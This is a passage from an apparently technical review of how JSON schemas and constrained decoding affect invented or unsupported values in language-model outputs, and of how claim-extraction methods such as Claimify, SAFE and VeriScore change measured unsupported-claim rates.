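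If constrained decoding changes only the format, it moves records from the bottom row to the top row of the same column. `{"enrolled": "240"}` becomes usable, while `{"enrolled": "420"}` becomes an error that the validator no longer stops. The number of wrong records that reach other software can therefore rise even if the model makes no new mistakes. (A constraint can also change the answer itself, sometimes for the worse.)

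### How often are valid records wrong?

The benchmark by Singh and colleagues covers the widest range of models and material. Besides its 5,000 text records, it has 209 based on document images and 115 based on recorded meetings. The 21 models (20 for the meetings) received only transcripts of the images and recordings, so the scores exclude mistakes in reading a scan or recognising speech. For each kind of source, the table lists the model with the most exact matches.

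| Source | Best model | Schema-valid | Values that match exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | GLM-4.7 | 97.2% | 83.0% |
| Image transcripts | Gemma 4 31B | 99.5% | 67.2% |
| Meeting transcripts | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 23.7% |

Models came close to perfect compliance mainly on text, where the median model met the schema 97.5% of the time. On image and meeting transcripts, several models fell below 80%. Validity was also a poor guide to which model was most accurate. On meetings, Nemotron 3 Nano produced valid records 99.1% of the time, well ahead of Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only 15.2% of its values matched.

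The scoring program compares each value with a reference answer, not with the source, so these percentages do not measure whether the source supports the value. Exact matching also rejects correct answers that are worded differently and gives zero to correct list items that are in a different position from the reference.

The benchmark has a more lenient score called "faithfulness", but this measures only shared words. After removing punctuation and articles such as "the", it calculates:

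score = 2 × shared words ÷ (words in the reference + words in the answer)

Applying this formula to three of the benchmark's own examples shows how far it can depart from meaning.

| Reference | Model's answer | Same meaning? | "Faithfulness" |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | United States | Yes, for a nationality | 0 |
| December 1st | First of December | Yes | 0.40 |
| 15 to 35 years | 25 to 35 | No | 0.57 |

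The wrong age range gets the highest score of the three because it shares "to" and "35" with the reference.

Invalid records get zero on both scores, but this explains little of the poor result on meetings. Dividing Gemini 2.5 Flash's 23.7% by its 86.0% pass rate gives only about 28% among valid records. Length may matter more, since the average meeting transcript was about eight times as long as the average text source. Some of the remaining mismatches will be correct answers in different words, so the true error rate is probably lower than the scores suggest. The ranking also includes the authors' own product, Interfaze-Beta, which came sixth overall.

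In *Schema-Validated LLM Workflows*, Shapiro, Al-Khatib and colleagues (2026) connected one model, GPT-4o mini, to Python software in six different ways and ran each version on the same synthetic invoices, policies, reports and other material. Scoring programs designed for particular business tasks flagged any valid output that scored below 0.99 out of 1. They flagged 642 of 1,194 valid outputs (54%) for extracting data from documents and 370 of 609 (61%) for answering policy questions, but only 9 of 737 (1%) for summaries. Nobody has confirmed the flags by hand, and a single imperfect detail could trigger one. The figure for summaries may be low partly because their scoring program was easier to satisfy.

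The same experiment shows that a validity rate can depend heavily on the software around a model. Two of the six implementations always produced valid outputs, while the direct connection, which had no added framework, did so 38.8% of the time. On three of the five tasks, exactly one third of its outputs were valid. The experiment ran each item three times, so two of the three runs seem to have failed almost completely, perhaps because of a technical fault.

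The direct connection's valid outputs were apparently no worse than those of the other implementations. On document extraction, it had an average quality score of 0.307 and a pass rate of 33.3%. If invalid outputs scored zero, its valid ones averaged about 0.92, which matches the scores of the two implementations that never failed.

### What does a format constraint repair?

Constraints can raise measured accuracy as well as validity. In *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, Chavan (2026) tested five small models on 14 tasks, first without a constraint and then with Outlines and XGrammar. Both tools raised every model to 100% validity. The table gives the results for XGrammar.

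| Model | Valid without constraint | Content accuracy without constraint | Content accuracy with XGrammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 92.9% | 87.1% | 94.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 78.6% | 77.1% | 98.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 78.6% | 77.7% | 99.1% |
| Phi-4-mini | 92.9% | 92.9% | 100% |
| Qwen3 4B | 100% | 100% | 100% |

These gains help anyone who has to use the output, but with only 14 tasks, a single failure lowers validity by about seven points. Much of the improvement also seems to come from answers that were already right but in the wrong form. On a receipt task, two models wrote prices as text, such as "4.98" or "$4.98", where the schema required a number. The constraint forced them to write the number 4.98, and their score on that task rose from zero to full marks.

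Enforcing the schema made less difference to content on harder material. Singh and colleagues tested three models on meeting transcripts and found that enforcement changed the share of matching values by between −0.7 and +3.3 percentage points.

Verma found a similar limit with tool calls, in which a model asks other software to run a function with particular inputs. The test checked whether each call was well formed and whether it had the expected function and inputs. For Qwen3 8B, enforcing the schema raised the share of well-formed calls from 84.5% to 100%, but the share of correct calls rose only from 52.0% to 57.5%. Verma suggests that the additional correct calls already had the right function and inputs and only needed their format fixed, though the published totals do not show what happened to each call. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B already produced well-formed calls every time, and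 the schema left their accuracy unchanged at 55.5% and 54.5%.

A model can also make a well-formed call when it should make none. When none of the available functions suited the request, Qwen3 8B correctly made no call 91.5% of the time, compared with 79.0% for Llama and 46.0% for Mistral. Llama and Mistral were almost equally accurate when a call was needed, so neither their format nor their accuracy on those requests revealed the gap between them.

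The opposite error is to leave out a call that the task requires. One of Chavan's tasks asked for a web search and then an email. Qwen3 0.6B produced only the search, with or without a constraint, and the schema accepted this because it required at least one call. A stricter schema could require two calls, but it could not ensure that the second was useful. On the same task, Llama 3.2 1B with XGrammar made both calls, filled in every required field and received full marks, although the body of its email was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." Because that text contains no claims, a count of unsupported claims would not have caught the failure either.

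## Can a schema cause unsupported claims?

The schema for the trial record requires a "certainty" field set to "low", "moderate" or "high". Nothing in S1 to S3 grades the strength of the result, so any record that meets this schema contains an unsupported claim.

Constrained decoding also prevents a model from answering "unknown" when the schema does not permit that value. Suppose a model gives a probability of 90% to "unknown", 6% to "moderate" and 4% to the other two permitted values together. Because "unknown" is blocked, the record will probably contain "moderate", with no sign that the model strongly favoured "unknown". If the schema permitted "unknown", the model could record that the evidence is absent, although many models do not use such an option.

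### Questions that the input cannot answer

Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, tested models on inputs that lacked the answer by design. One was a social media post that showed 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but not the text of any reply. Each model had to describe how people had reacted, which nobody could know from the post. The post and the question stayed the same, and only the answer format changed:

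- prose of two to four sentences
- a JSON schema with an escape value in every field ("insufficient_evidence" for closed lists of permitted values, null for strings and arrays)
- a JSON schema with required fields and no escape value.

Each of the thirteen models had 40 trials per format, except Claude Opus 4.8, which had 53 in each JSON format. The table shows the share of trials in which a model invented a reaction.

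| Model | Prose | Schema with escape value | Schema without |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 e4B | 65% | 92% | 100% |
| Seven other open-weight models | 82–100% | 98–100% | 100% |

For GPT-5.5, the format clearly made the difference. Usman's broader claim, that the form itself causes hallucination, fits the other models less well. Sonnet and most of the open-weight models nearly always invented a reaction in prose too, so the schema could raise their rate only slightly.

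Haiku has a zero in the last column because it refused all 40 times and returned prose explaining why it could not complete the fields, not because it found an honest way to fill in the form. Opus refused in 39 of its 53 trials. Software that expects JSON cannot distinguish such a refusal from a crash, and a developer who monitored only schema validity would rank Haiku far below GPT-5.5.

A second set of inputs was 20 customer support tickets for phone calls that nobody had transcribed. GPT-5.5 again invented content only when the schema had no escape value, but how often it did so depended on the type of field. It chose a mood for the customer from the closed list in all 20 trials, for instance "frustrated" because the ticket had high priority and the customer had called before. It invented entries for the list of complaints, which had a minimum length, in three trials. It never invented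 a quotation from the customer, because it could write "no quote available" in that free-text field, although a program that treats the field as a quotation would then store that phrase as the customer's words.

The three Claude models invented nothing about the tickets in any format. Sonnet's results therefore ranged from 90% on one kind of input to zero on another with the same type of schema. All four commercial models filled in every field correctly when the ticket included the transcript, so general caution does not explain the refusals.

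Usman then enforced the schema on five open-weight models, which made a refusal in prose impossible. Even with an escape value available, they invented a reaction every time. The paper's text reports 203 trials, but the five rows of 40 in its table total 200, and the paper does not explain the difference. In those 200 trials, the models never used an escape value for the sentiment, the themes or the sample reaction. They used it 12 times for the level of controversy, after inventing everything else. Usman concludes that the models noticed the option and declined to use it where it mattered. But all 12 cases came from two models. The other three never used the option, so their results do not show whether they noticed it.

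Instructing models not to guess did not reliably prevent invention either. In an earlier version of the task, the instruction cut invention from 39% to 4% when models answered in prose. With required fields, it made no difference to four of the six models tested, though each had only ten trials. Phi-4's rate fell from 100% to zero because it returned a record full of nulls.

A single independent researcher ran the study, which covers two narrow domains, both with synthetic inputs in English. The effect could be much larger or smaller for invoices or medical records. Still, GPT-5.5's change from 2% to 100% is far too large to be chance.

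### Minimum list lengths

A schema can also require a list to have a minimum number of entries. Barali and Paudel (2026), in *Padding to k*, examined what happens when a document contains too few. In one case, the schema required at least three requests, but the email contained only one, for an estimate of how much time its recipient would spend on certain matters. Qwen3.5-9B returned that request, a sentence saying that the accountants realised the answer would be a guess, and the sign-off "Thanks, Alan".

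Each entry in that list amounts to two claims, that its words appear in the email and that they are a request. All three entries pass a check that the words appear in the email. The last two are still wrong because they are not requests.

Barali and Paudel gave eight open-weight models 558 real documents, including emails, receipts, job advertisements and medical case reports. Some schemas required at least three or five items. When a document held fewer than that, models often listed too many, even when the schema had no minimum.

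| Minimum in the schema | Lists with too many entries |
|---|---|
| None | 34.5% |
| Stated, not enforced | 55.4% |
| Enforced by the decoder | 90.1% |

The last figure mostly reflects the decoder, which blocks shorter lists, so the content of the extra entries is more informative. Under an enforced minimum, an automatic matcher classed about 80% of the extra entries as real document text of the wrong kind. The matcher agreed with human labels in 85% of such cases. Under a stated minimum, about 47% of all extra entries passed the check against the source, so this check would miss nearly half of the errors.

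Two controls show that unfilled places in the list cause the padding. Stating a minimum did not lengthen lists when the document already contained enough items. Stating a maximum of the same size left the share of over-long lists almost unchanged, at 35.7%.

The schema required three entries, and the prompt told the models to list all the requests. When there is only one request, a model cannot truthfully follow both instructions. Barali and Paudel give priority to the prompt because a short list is correct, while a padded list passes every format check despite being wrong. One could argue that the models padded the list because the schema told them to, but the added entries are false whichever instruction takes priority.

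Schemas rarely require three or five entries in a list. In a collection of 9,542 real schemas, 7.7% required at least one entry in a list of strings or objects, and 0.3% required two or more. But even a minimum of one can lead models to return false entries when the document has nothing to list. On 105 such documents, models returned at least one false entry 34.9% of the time with no minimum, 42.3% with a stated minimum of one, and 82.4% with an enforced minimum of one. The study included no closed models, which may return false entries less often.

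### Null, missing and invented values

A field in a JSON record can have a value, contain an explicit null, or be missing. An evaluator needs to distinguish all three to tell invented values from omitted ones. Suppose the trial schema had one field for the number of patients enrolled, which S1 gives as 240, and another for the number who left because of side effects, which it does not give.

| Output | Patients enrolled | Patients who left because of side effects |
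|---|---|---|
| A number | Correct if it is 240 | Invention |
| Null | Omission | Correct |
| Field missing | Omission | Depends on the scoring rule |

Two unrelated benchmarks, both called *ExtractBench*, treat the last row differently. The one from the company Contextual AI (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) keeps a missing field separate from an explicit null. It counts an omission when the reference has a value and the output lacks the field, and a hallucination when the reference is null and the output has a value. The larger one, from the company LlamaIndex (Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, 2026), scores a missing field the same as a null, so a system earns credit for leaving out a field that is blank in the document.

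Crediting correct nulls is sensible, because otherwise a system would gain nothing by leaving a blank field blank. But if missing fields get the same credit, even an empty record would score 60% on a form with 100 single-value fields, 60 of them blank.

LlamaIndex's score also hides the difference between the two errors in single-value fields, since an omission and an invention each lower precision and recall by the same amount. This matters because Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues describe inventing values for blank fields as the characteristic error on dense forms. For lists of records, the score is more useful. On documents of more than 50 pages, Gemini 3.5 Flash had a precision of 83.7% but a recall of only 26.5%, which means that it mostly dropped records and invented few. (LlamaIndex's own product ranked first of the 14 systems in the benchmark.)

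An explicit null can be an unsupported claim. If the instructions define null as "not in the document", a null for the number of patients enrolled conflicts with S1. A missing field is not such a claim, and may only mean that the output was cut short. JSON Schema lets a developer require the field and permit null in it, for example with `"type": ["integer", "null"]`. The model then has to mark each gap with null, and an evaluator can check each null like any other claim.

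### Do format limits make reasoning worse?

A schema might also lead to unsupported claims when the evidence is sufficient, if it makes the model worse at working out the answer. Ray's 180-minute meeting, requested as 30 minutes, came from an experiment that tested this. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model, turned 200 requests into calendar entries. Every entry was schema-valid in both conditions, but 91.5% were right when the prompt only described the format, compared with 48.0% when the same schema was enforced. Of the 104 errors under enforcement, 102 were in the duration alone. This narrow pattern looks more like a specific fault in how the model writes numbers under the constraint than a general loss of reasoning.

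Ray's main experiment covered three models with fewer than two billion parameters and simple tasks such as arithmetic and logic.

| Measure | Format described in the prompt | Schema enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Schema-valid | 61.5% | 100% |
| Right answer, in any format | 19.7% | 11.0% |
| Schema-valid and right | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Schema-valid but wrong | 49.5% | 88.9% |

Enforcing the schema barely changed the share of usable right answers, but many more wrong answers passed the validator. One of the three models, SmolLM2-1.7B, became more accurate under the constraint, so even small models don't always lose accuracy.

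*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) began the dispute over larger models by reporting that format restrictions reduced reasoning, and that stricter ones generally did more harm. GPT-3.5 Turbo did badly in JSON mode on a puzzle that involved joining the last letters of several names. Every response put the "answer" field before the "reason" field, so the model committed to an answer before working it out. On classification tasks, JSON mode often did as well as prose or better, perhaps because it limited the possible answers.

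*Say What You Mean*, Kurt's reply on behalf of .txt, points out that the prompts for prose and JSON differed, and that one JSON prompt mentioned neither JSON nor the required fields. In new runs with Llama 3 8B and better prompts, structured output scored slightly higher than unstructured output on all three reasoning tasks (78% against 77%, 77% against 73%, and 44% against 41%). The criticism of the prompts is convincing, but the new runs cover one small model, and .txt has a commercial interest in the result because it sells software for structured generation.

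In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) measured the effect of requesting a format in the prompt separately from the effect of enforcing it during decoding. The earlier dispute had partly mixed the two. Across six open-weight models, the request alone lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 percentage points, and enforcement lowered it by another 1.6. Three recent closed models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano) lost almost no accuracy from the request, and often did better with it.

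*Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) seems to contradict this, because Haiku 4.5's score on hard mathematics problems fell from 88.7% to 52.5% when it had to answer in JSON. But the format was unusually demanding, requiring the model to restate the problem, list the known values, describe an approach and verify each step. Much of the loss came from responses cut off by the length limit. When Haiku gave the same information in prose, it scored 80.7%.

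Length does not explain every loss, since GPT-4o mini lost 28 points even when Fan gave it enough room to finish. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% with or without JSON, and Fan argues that a format does harm only when the task is already close to the limit of what a model can do. Claude Opus 4.7's drop from 96.2% to 91.0% on competition mathematics supports this, but the difference is only seven answers out of 133. Fan also cites a causal analysis by Yuan and colleagues (2026) that found no effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

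On this evidence, a simple format probably has little or no effect on a strong recent model's performance, but a long schema can make a small model, or one with a tight length limit, perform much worse. These experiments used only questions that had answers, so they do not measure how often a format leads a model to invent an answer when there is none.

### What schema authors can change

The simplest change is to add an escape value to every field whose answer might be missing from the source. In Usman's experiment, this was enough for GPT-5.5. Opus used the escape value in 91% of trials, but Haiku used it in only 42% and Sonnet in 10%. Developers should therefore test their own model on inputs with the answer removed, and also on inputs that contain the answer, to catch a model that overuses the escape value.

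The safest choice for lists is to set no minimum length unless every document is certain to contain enough items. Barali and Paudel tested two ways to reduce the damage when a minimum is necessary. The first allowed "N/A" as an entry under an enforced minimum, which cut the share of over-long lists from 90.1% to 51.0%, although the two smallest models barely used it. The second added the line "If the document contains fewer than k, list all available ones" to a stated minimum of k. This brought the share of over-long lists slightly below its level with no minimum, but the models missed 24.3% of the true items, compared with 17.0% without a minimum.

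Developers should also be careful with automatic retries, in which software responds to an invalid record by sending the validation error back to the model. When Barali and Paudel did this with lists that were shorter than the minimum, padding became far more common. For Qwen3.5-9B, the share of lists with too many entries was 10.0% before the retry and 69.0% after it. Kimi K3's share went up from 14.0% to 78.3%. Some of the original lists were short because the document was short, so the retry turned correct records into wrong ones.

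Letting the model reason before it fills in the record helps with difficult questions. A developer can add a separate formatting step or use a single step with a reasoning field before the answer. In Fan's tests, prompting the model to reason first and format afterwards recovered about 80% of the lost accuracy for Haiku and 87% for GPT-4o mini. Lee and colleagues also recovered most of the loss in open-weight models by separating the two steps.

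Qwen3.5-9B padded its outputs more often with its reasoning mode on. Given a stated minimum number of entries, it returned too many 81–83% of the time with reasoning on, compared with 43–47% with it off. In nearly nine out of ten of the padded outputs with reasoning on, the reasoning contained a phrase acknowledging the shortfall.

Large schemas may need splitting into smaller ones, though Ferguson and colleagues did not test whether this would help. None of the six models they tested produced a valid record for a financial schema with 369 fields. Turning on the providers' own schema enforcement reduced the share of valid records across the benchmark from 51% to 37%. Most of that drop came from a schema for CVs, which every provider rejected as unsupported.

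A schema could also permit a short refusal record in place of the full one. On some of the support tickets, Opus produced such a record, with a status of "insufficient_data" and a reason, without being offered the option. Software can read a refusal in this form and pass the case to a person. Usman recommends training models to respond this way, but did not test whether other models would do so if the schema allowed it.

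## How are claims extracted from an output, and what goes wrong?

An unsupported-claim rate covers only the claims that reach the verifier, so the extraction step can change the rate before anyone checks the evidence. Metropolitansky and Larson ran four extraction methods on the same 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot. After removing duplicates, they had between 7,475 and 29,036 claims, depending on the method. Records are also a problem because a value such as "adults" is not a claim until someone supplies the rest of the sentence.

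### Extracting claims from prose

Claimify (Metropolitansky and Larson, February 2025) takes a question and its answer and processes the answer in four stages, the last three of which use a language model.

1. Software splits the answer into sentences and attaches context to each one. In the published experiments, this was the five sentences before it and, for the next stage only, the five after it.
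2. In the selection stage, the model decides whether the sentence contains anything that someone could check. If only part of it does, the model keeps that part. A sentence about an explosion that spins a neutron star at "mind blowing speeds" of up to 600 rotations per second keeps the figure and loses "mind blowing".
3. In the disambiguation stage, the model looks for wording with more than one reading and judges whether the question and context would lead most readers to the same one. If so, it rewrites the sentence to make that reading clear. If not, Claimify drops the whole sentence, including any parts that are clear.
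4. In the decomposition stage, the model writes standalone claims. It puts in brackets anything it inferred from the context, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]".

Disambiguation is the most unusual stage. One answer mentioned the announcement of "the winning project by Ryo Taniguchi", which could mean that Taniguchi announced the project or created it. Evidence might support one reading and contradict the other, so guessing could lead to a verdict on a claim the answer never made. Dropping the sentence avoids this but leaves its content unchecked.

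Selection can also remove a claim that should be checked. For example, if the trial record's finding were written in prose, a model might treat "is well tolerated" as an opinion and remove it before verification.

SAFE and VeriScore, both from 2024, extract claims differently. SAFE first splits each sentence into claims without any context, then revises each claim with the whole answer in view. It has no instructions for sentences with nothing to check. VeriScore uses a single prompt to find checkable content, split it into claims and add context, and shows the model the three sentences before the one being processed and the one after. Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026) note in *TriQua* that SAFE mainly replaces pronouns and vague references, whereas VeriScore mainly adds time and place. Neither method has a way to set aside a sentence that remains ambiguous.

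These choices greatly affect how many sentences yield claims. Human annotators found a checkable claim in about 63% of the sentences in the Copilot answers. Claimify extracted claims from 58.3% of sentences, SAFE from 98.7% and VeriScore from 40.4%.

### Extracting claims from a record

Without a language model, software can list each value in a record with its path (the field names that lead to it). *STAGE* (Ahn, Son and Yu, 2026) does this to check the training data it builds from spreadsheets. A value passes if it appears in the source text, so this check also accepts a number from the source that is in the wrong field.

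A claim needs to be a full sentence before anyone can judge whether a text supports it. In question answering, for example, a short answer means little without its question. *Can NLI Models Verify QA Systems' Predictions?* (2021) describes a system that combines each question and answer into a statement before checking it against a text. Simple rules for combining them can fail. Given a question about "the first vice president of India who became the president later", an earlier converter put the answer in place of "who" instead of at the end, where it belonged.

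The question can also limit what the answer claims. In an example from *CoverBench* (2024), the question asks for the population of Europe to the nearest million, and the answer is "741,000,000". The full claim is that the population, rounded to the nearest million, is 741,000,000. If the extracted claim leaves out the rounding, a verifier could reject it because the source gives a more precise figure.

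In a record, the field name largely determines which question the value answers. It can also affect the value the model writes, as Le (2026) found in *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding*. Le changed only the name of a reasoning field, from "steps" to an instruction to solve the problem step by step. On school mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 81.3% to 89.1% for Qwen2.5-7B but fell from 60.5% to 48.5% for Llama 3.2 3B. Newer and larger models may react less. Still, an evaluator should build claims from the field names the model saw, not from labels a developer added later for display.

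Neighbouring fields matter too, because one field can limit another. *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information* (2026) describes rules for turning triplets of subject, relation and object into sentences. If the object is missing, the sentence omits it, as in "Teammates communicate". Doing the same with a record could be misleading. If "population" were null in the trial record, omitting it would turn the finding into a claim about everyone.

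Two fields in the trial record have more than one reasonable reading. "Population" could mean the people the result applies to or the people who took part. "Certainty" could mean the strength of the evidence or the model's confidence in its own answer, which S1 to S3 can neither confirm nor refute. The table shows two defensible lists of claims, both judged against S1 to S3.

| Field | List A | List B |
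|---|---|---|
| finding | The drug lowers systolic blood pressure by 6 mmHg: partly supported | The same claim: partly supported |
| finding | The drug is well tolerated: not addressed | The same claim: not addressed |
| population | The result applies to adults: partly supported | The trial's participants were adults: fully supported |
| certainty | The certainty of the finding is high: not addressed | No claim about the trial |
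| Unsupported-claim rate | 4 of 4 (100%) | 2 of 3 (67%) |

Both lists leave out the "evidence" field, which amounts to a claim that S2 supports the finding and needs a check of its own.

Whoever designs the schema can prevent this disagreement by describing what each field means and writing a template sentence for it, such as "The finding applies to {population}". Software can then fill in the templates for short fields, so only free-text fields, such as "finding", still need a language model to extract claims.

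### Three tests of an extractor

Metropolitansky and Larson propose three tests for a list of claims:

- Entailment: if the original output is true, each extracted claim must also be true.
- Coverage: the claims include all the checkable information in the output and leave out the rest.
- Decontextualization: each claim carries the context it needs to be judged on its own.

The entailment test compares a claim with the output it came from, not with the evidence, so an extractor that faithfully reproduces a false statement still passes.

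To measure coverage, three annotators labelled 6,490 sentences from the Copilot answers according to whether each contained a checkable claim. Their agreement was fairly good, rising from 0.44 in the first practice round to 0.72 in the final one on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. One annotator was an author of the study and made the final decision on most disagreements.

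GPT-4o then split the sentences into smaller pieces of information, labelled each piece as checkable or not, and judged whether the extracted claims included it. The table shows the results and those for DnD, another 2024 method, which splits sentences and adds context in one prompt.

| Measure | Claimify | SAFE | VeriScore | DnD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims extracted | 12,533 | 24,185 | 7,475 | 29,036 |
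| Claims entailed by the output | 99.0% | 96.6% | 99.2% | 89.1% |
| Checkable information included | 87.6% | 87.4% | 56.1% | 92.2% |
| Uncheckable information included | 11.2% | 73.8% | 3.1% | 80.5% |

VeriScore's claims were almost all faithful to the answers, so a test of entailment alone would have ranked it first, but they omitted 44% of the checkable information. Claimify and SAFE included nearly equal shares of the checkable information, but SAFE also included most of the opinions and other uncheckable content.

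Claimify's coverage is probably lower than the figure in the table. The evaluation excluded sentences that Claimify had dropped as ambiguous, although some contained checkable information. These, along with fragments and other unusable sentences, made up about 9% of the total.

GPT-4o both wrote the claims and graded them for entailment, which means deciding whether one text follows from another. To check its grades, Metropolitansky and Larson labelled 80 claims themselves. They also tried a smaller off-the-shelf model trained to judge entailment.

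| Verifier | Text it received | Conflicts with the authors' labels |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment model | The source sentence | 32 of 80 |
| Entailment model | The question, context and source sentence | 12 of 80 |
| Prompted GPT-4o | The question, context and source sentence | 5 of 80 |

When the entailment model received only the source sentence, it rejected claims that relied on context outside that sentence. For example, the claim extracted from "However, it was not implemented until 1998" named the programming language Plankalkül, which was mentioned in the previous sentence. Adding the context helped, but the text often exceeded the model's 512-token limit, and the model struggled with claims that combined several parts of the text.

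The prompted model was clearly better, though with only 80 claims, its true rate of conflict could be from about 3% to 14%. In three of the five conflicts, it accepted a claim that the output did not entail. One claim described the Curiosity rover as NASA's, which is true but did not appear in the answer.

All four extraction methods ran on a version of GPT-4o that newer models have replaced, so the scores and the ranking may not hold for current systems. Newer models still seem to have difficulty choosing the right claims. *Do Companies Deliver on Their IPO Claims?* (2026) tested ten models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 4.5, on finding claims in companies' stock-market filings. Precision was below 18% for every model, and the best F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale of 0 to 100, was 27.6.

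This task was harder than listing every claim in a short answer. The models had to find particular kinds of claims in full filings, and the scoring compared their wording and location with passages that people had chosen. A low score therefore does not mean that the models invented claims. They did much better at sorting claims into categories when the researchers supplied the claims, so a test that starts with a ready-made list can miss the weakest part of the process, which is finding the claims.

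There is not always one correct list of facts to compare against. In *Dissecting Atomic Facts*, Schmidt, Keim and Dennig (2025) gave people and models the same guidelines for listing the facts in German administrative documents. Agreement varied widely, even after several revisions of the guidelines. Annotators differed over how finely to split a sentence, which itself affects accuracy, and over whether to repeat a condition in every fact that depends on it. Because people disagree, a coverage score is relative to the reference list used. Only three documents had two human annotators. The models were older ones, such as GPT-4 and Llama 3, but their age does not affect the disagreement between people.

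### Does missing context change the verdict?

Readers can't easily tell from a claim alone whether it has enough context. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example "John Smith supports government regulations". It looks complete, but it came from a sentence about a podcast on electric vehicles, where Smith's support for regulation clashed with the host's free-market views. A verifier might find that Smith opposes healthcare regulation and reject the claim, although that finding does not conflict with the original sentence.

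A claim can also look incomplete without causing a verifier any difficulty. For example, the claim that "the court" halted the Florida recount and helped secure Bush's presidency doesn't name the court, but only the US Supreme Court fits.

Metropolitansky and Larson therefore test whether adding the context changes the verdict:

1. Write a second version of the claim with as much context as the question and answer provide. For John Smith, this version would mention the podcast and electric vehicles.
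2. Search for evidence separately for each version.
3. Compare the verdicts. Missing context has done harm if one version has support and the other doesn't.

They ran this test with two search systems. The verdict changed for 11.5% to 13.5% of claims, depending on the extraction method and the search system. Some of these changes may be noise, since two searches for the same claim can return different pages.

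The short version was supported and the fuller one was not for 6.5% to 8.2% of claims, and the reverse was true for 4.4% to 5.9%. Because these errors partly cancel out, missing context lowered the overall unsupported-claim rate by only about one to four percentage points. It changed the verdict on a much larger share of individual claims, which matters to anyone who uses the verdicts to correct an output.

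A claim can also receive the right verdict for the wrong reason. In another example, an extractor shortens a sentence describing Stephen Miller as the architect of Donald Trump's immigration policies to "Miller has been described as an architect". A checker could then find a John Miller who designs buildings and count the claim as supported. In the experiment, comparing verdicts alone would miss the 7.0% to 9.8% of claims for which both versions had support but the short version's evidence did not back the fuller one.

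The four methods differed little on this test. With Google Search, the share of claims that passed, including the check on reasons, ranged from 78.2% for SAFE to 80.6% for Claimify.

### How each error changes the rate

Suppose an output contains ten claims, three of them unsupported, so the true rate of unsupported claims is 30%. The table shows how a single extraction error would change the measured rate if the verifier made no mistakes.

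| Extraction error | Example | New rate |
|---|---|---|
| Omits an unsupported claim | "Well tolerated" is missing from the list | 2 of 9 (22%) |
| Omits a supported claim | The enrolment figure is missing | 3 of 9 (33%) |
| Adds an unsupported claim | "The drug is new" | 4 of 11 (36%) |
| Corrects an unsupported claim | The output has 9 mmHg, the extracted claim has 6 | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| Leaves a reference unresolved in a supported claim | "It fell by 6 mmHg" | 4 of 10 (40%) |
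| Treats an opinion as a fact | "The result is encouraging" | 4 of 11 (36%) |
| Removes a hedge from a supported claim | "May lower" becomes "lowers" | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| Removes a negation from a supported claim | "No patient fainted" becomes "patients fainted" | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| Removes an unsupported link between supported facts | "Pressure fell because patients took the drug" becomes "pressure fell" and "patients took the drug" | 2 of 11 (18%) |
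| Repeats a supported claim | The enrolment figure appears twice | 3 of 11 (27%) |
| Repeats an unsupported claim | "Well tolerated" appears twice | 4 of 11 (36%) |

Omissions can raise or lower the measured rate of unsupported claims, but they are unlikely to be random. An extractor that removes vague statements will tend to remove claims such as "well tolerated", which are often unsupported. Other omissions occur by design. The system in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) extracts at most four claims per sentence and ten per answer, so it would leave at least twenty claims unchecked in an answer with thirty.

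Content that the extractor invents usually raises the rate of unsupported claims, because the evidence rarely covers it. The exception is when the extractor corrects an error in the output. Huang (2025), in *DecMetrics*, gives the example of an actor's date of birth. If the model writes a false date and the extractor replaces it with the true one, the score improves even though the model never gave the true date.

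To prevent such repairs, the prompt in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* tells the extractor to copy each claim exactly, even if it seems implausible or contradictory. But the prompt also asks for standalone sentences. The extractor can't follow both instructions when a claim contains a word such as "it", because replacing that word with a name changes the wording and requires interpreting the text. Claimify's brackets are a reasonable compromise, because a reader can see which words the extractor added.

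An extractor can also remove a whole hedged statement instead of just the hedge. Claimify's selection stage classified a sentence saying that regenerative medicine "could revolutionize transplantation" as uncheckable speculation. That is sensible for a vague prediction, but evidence can support a statement like "the drug may cause fainting" in a medical record, so removing it would be an omission.

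Losing a negation during extraction is especially damaging because it reverses the claim. A supported claim then counts as unsupported, which raises the measured rate of unsupported claims, while a claim that the evidence contradicts may count as supported, which lowers the rate.

Links between facts are easy to lose because extractors are designed to split sentences. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026) therefore require the model to list the relations that the claims must preserve, such as cause, time, attribution and negation, before it splits a sentence. The rest of their procedure resembles Claimify's, but a single call to the model covers all the steps for a sentence.

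If an extractor repeats a claim, that claim counts more than once in the score. Huang points out that an extractor can raise a score just by paraphrasing supported claims several times. Adding context to claims can also cause repetition. Liu, Thoma and Rettinger give the example of a sentence stating that Ronaldo played for Corinthians and won two trophies there. Their extractor attached "played for Corinthians" to both trophies, producing four units from a sentence that contains three facts. Removing such repeats brought their scores closer to human ones.

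### A manual check of the effect on scores

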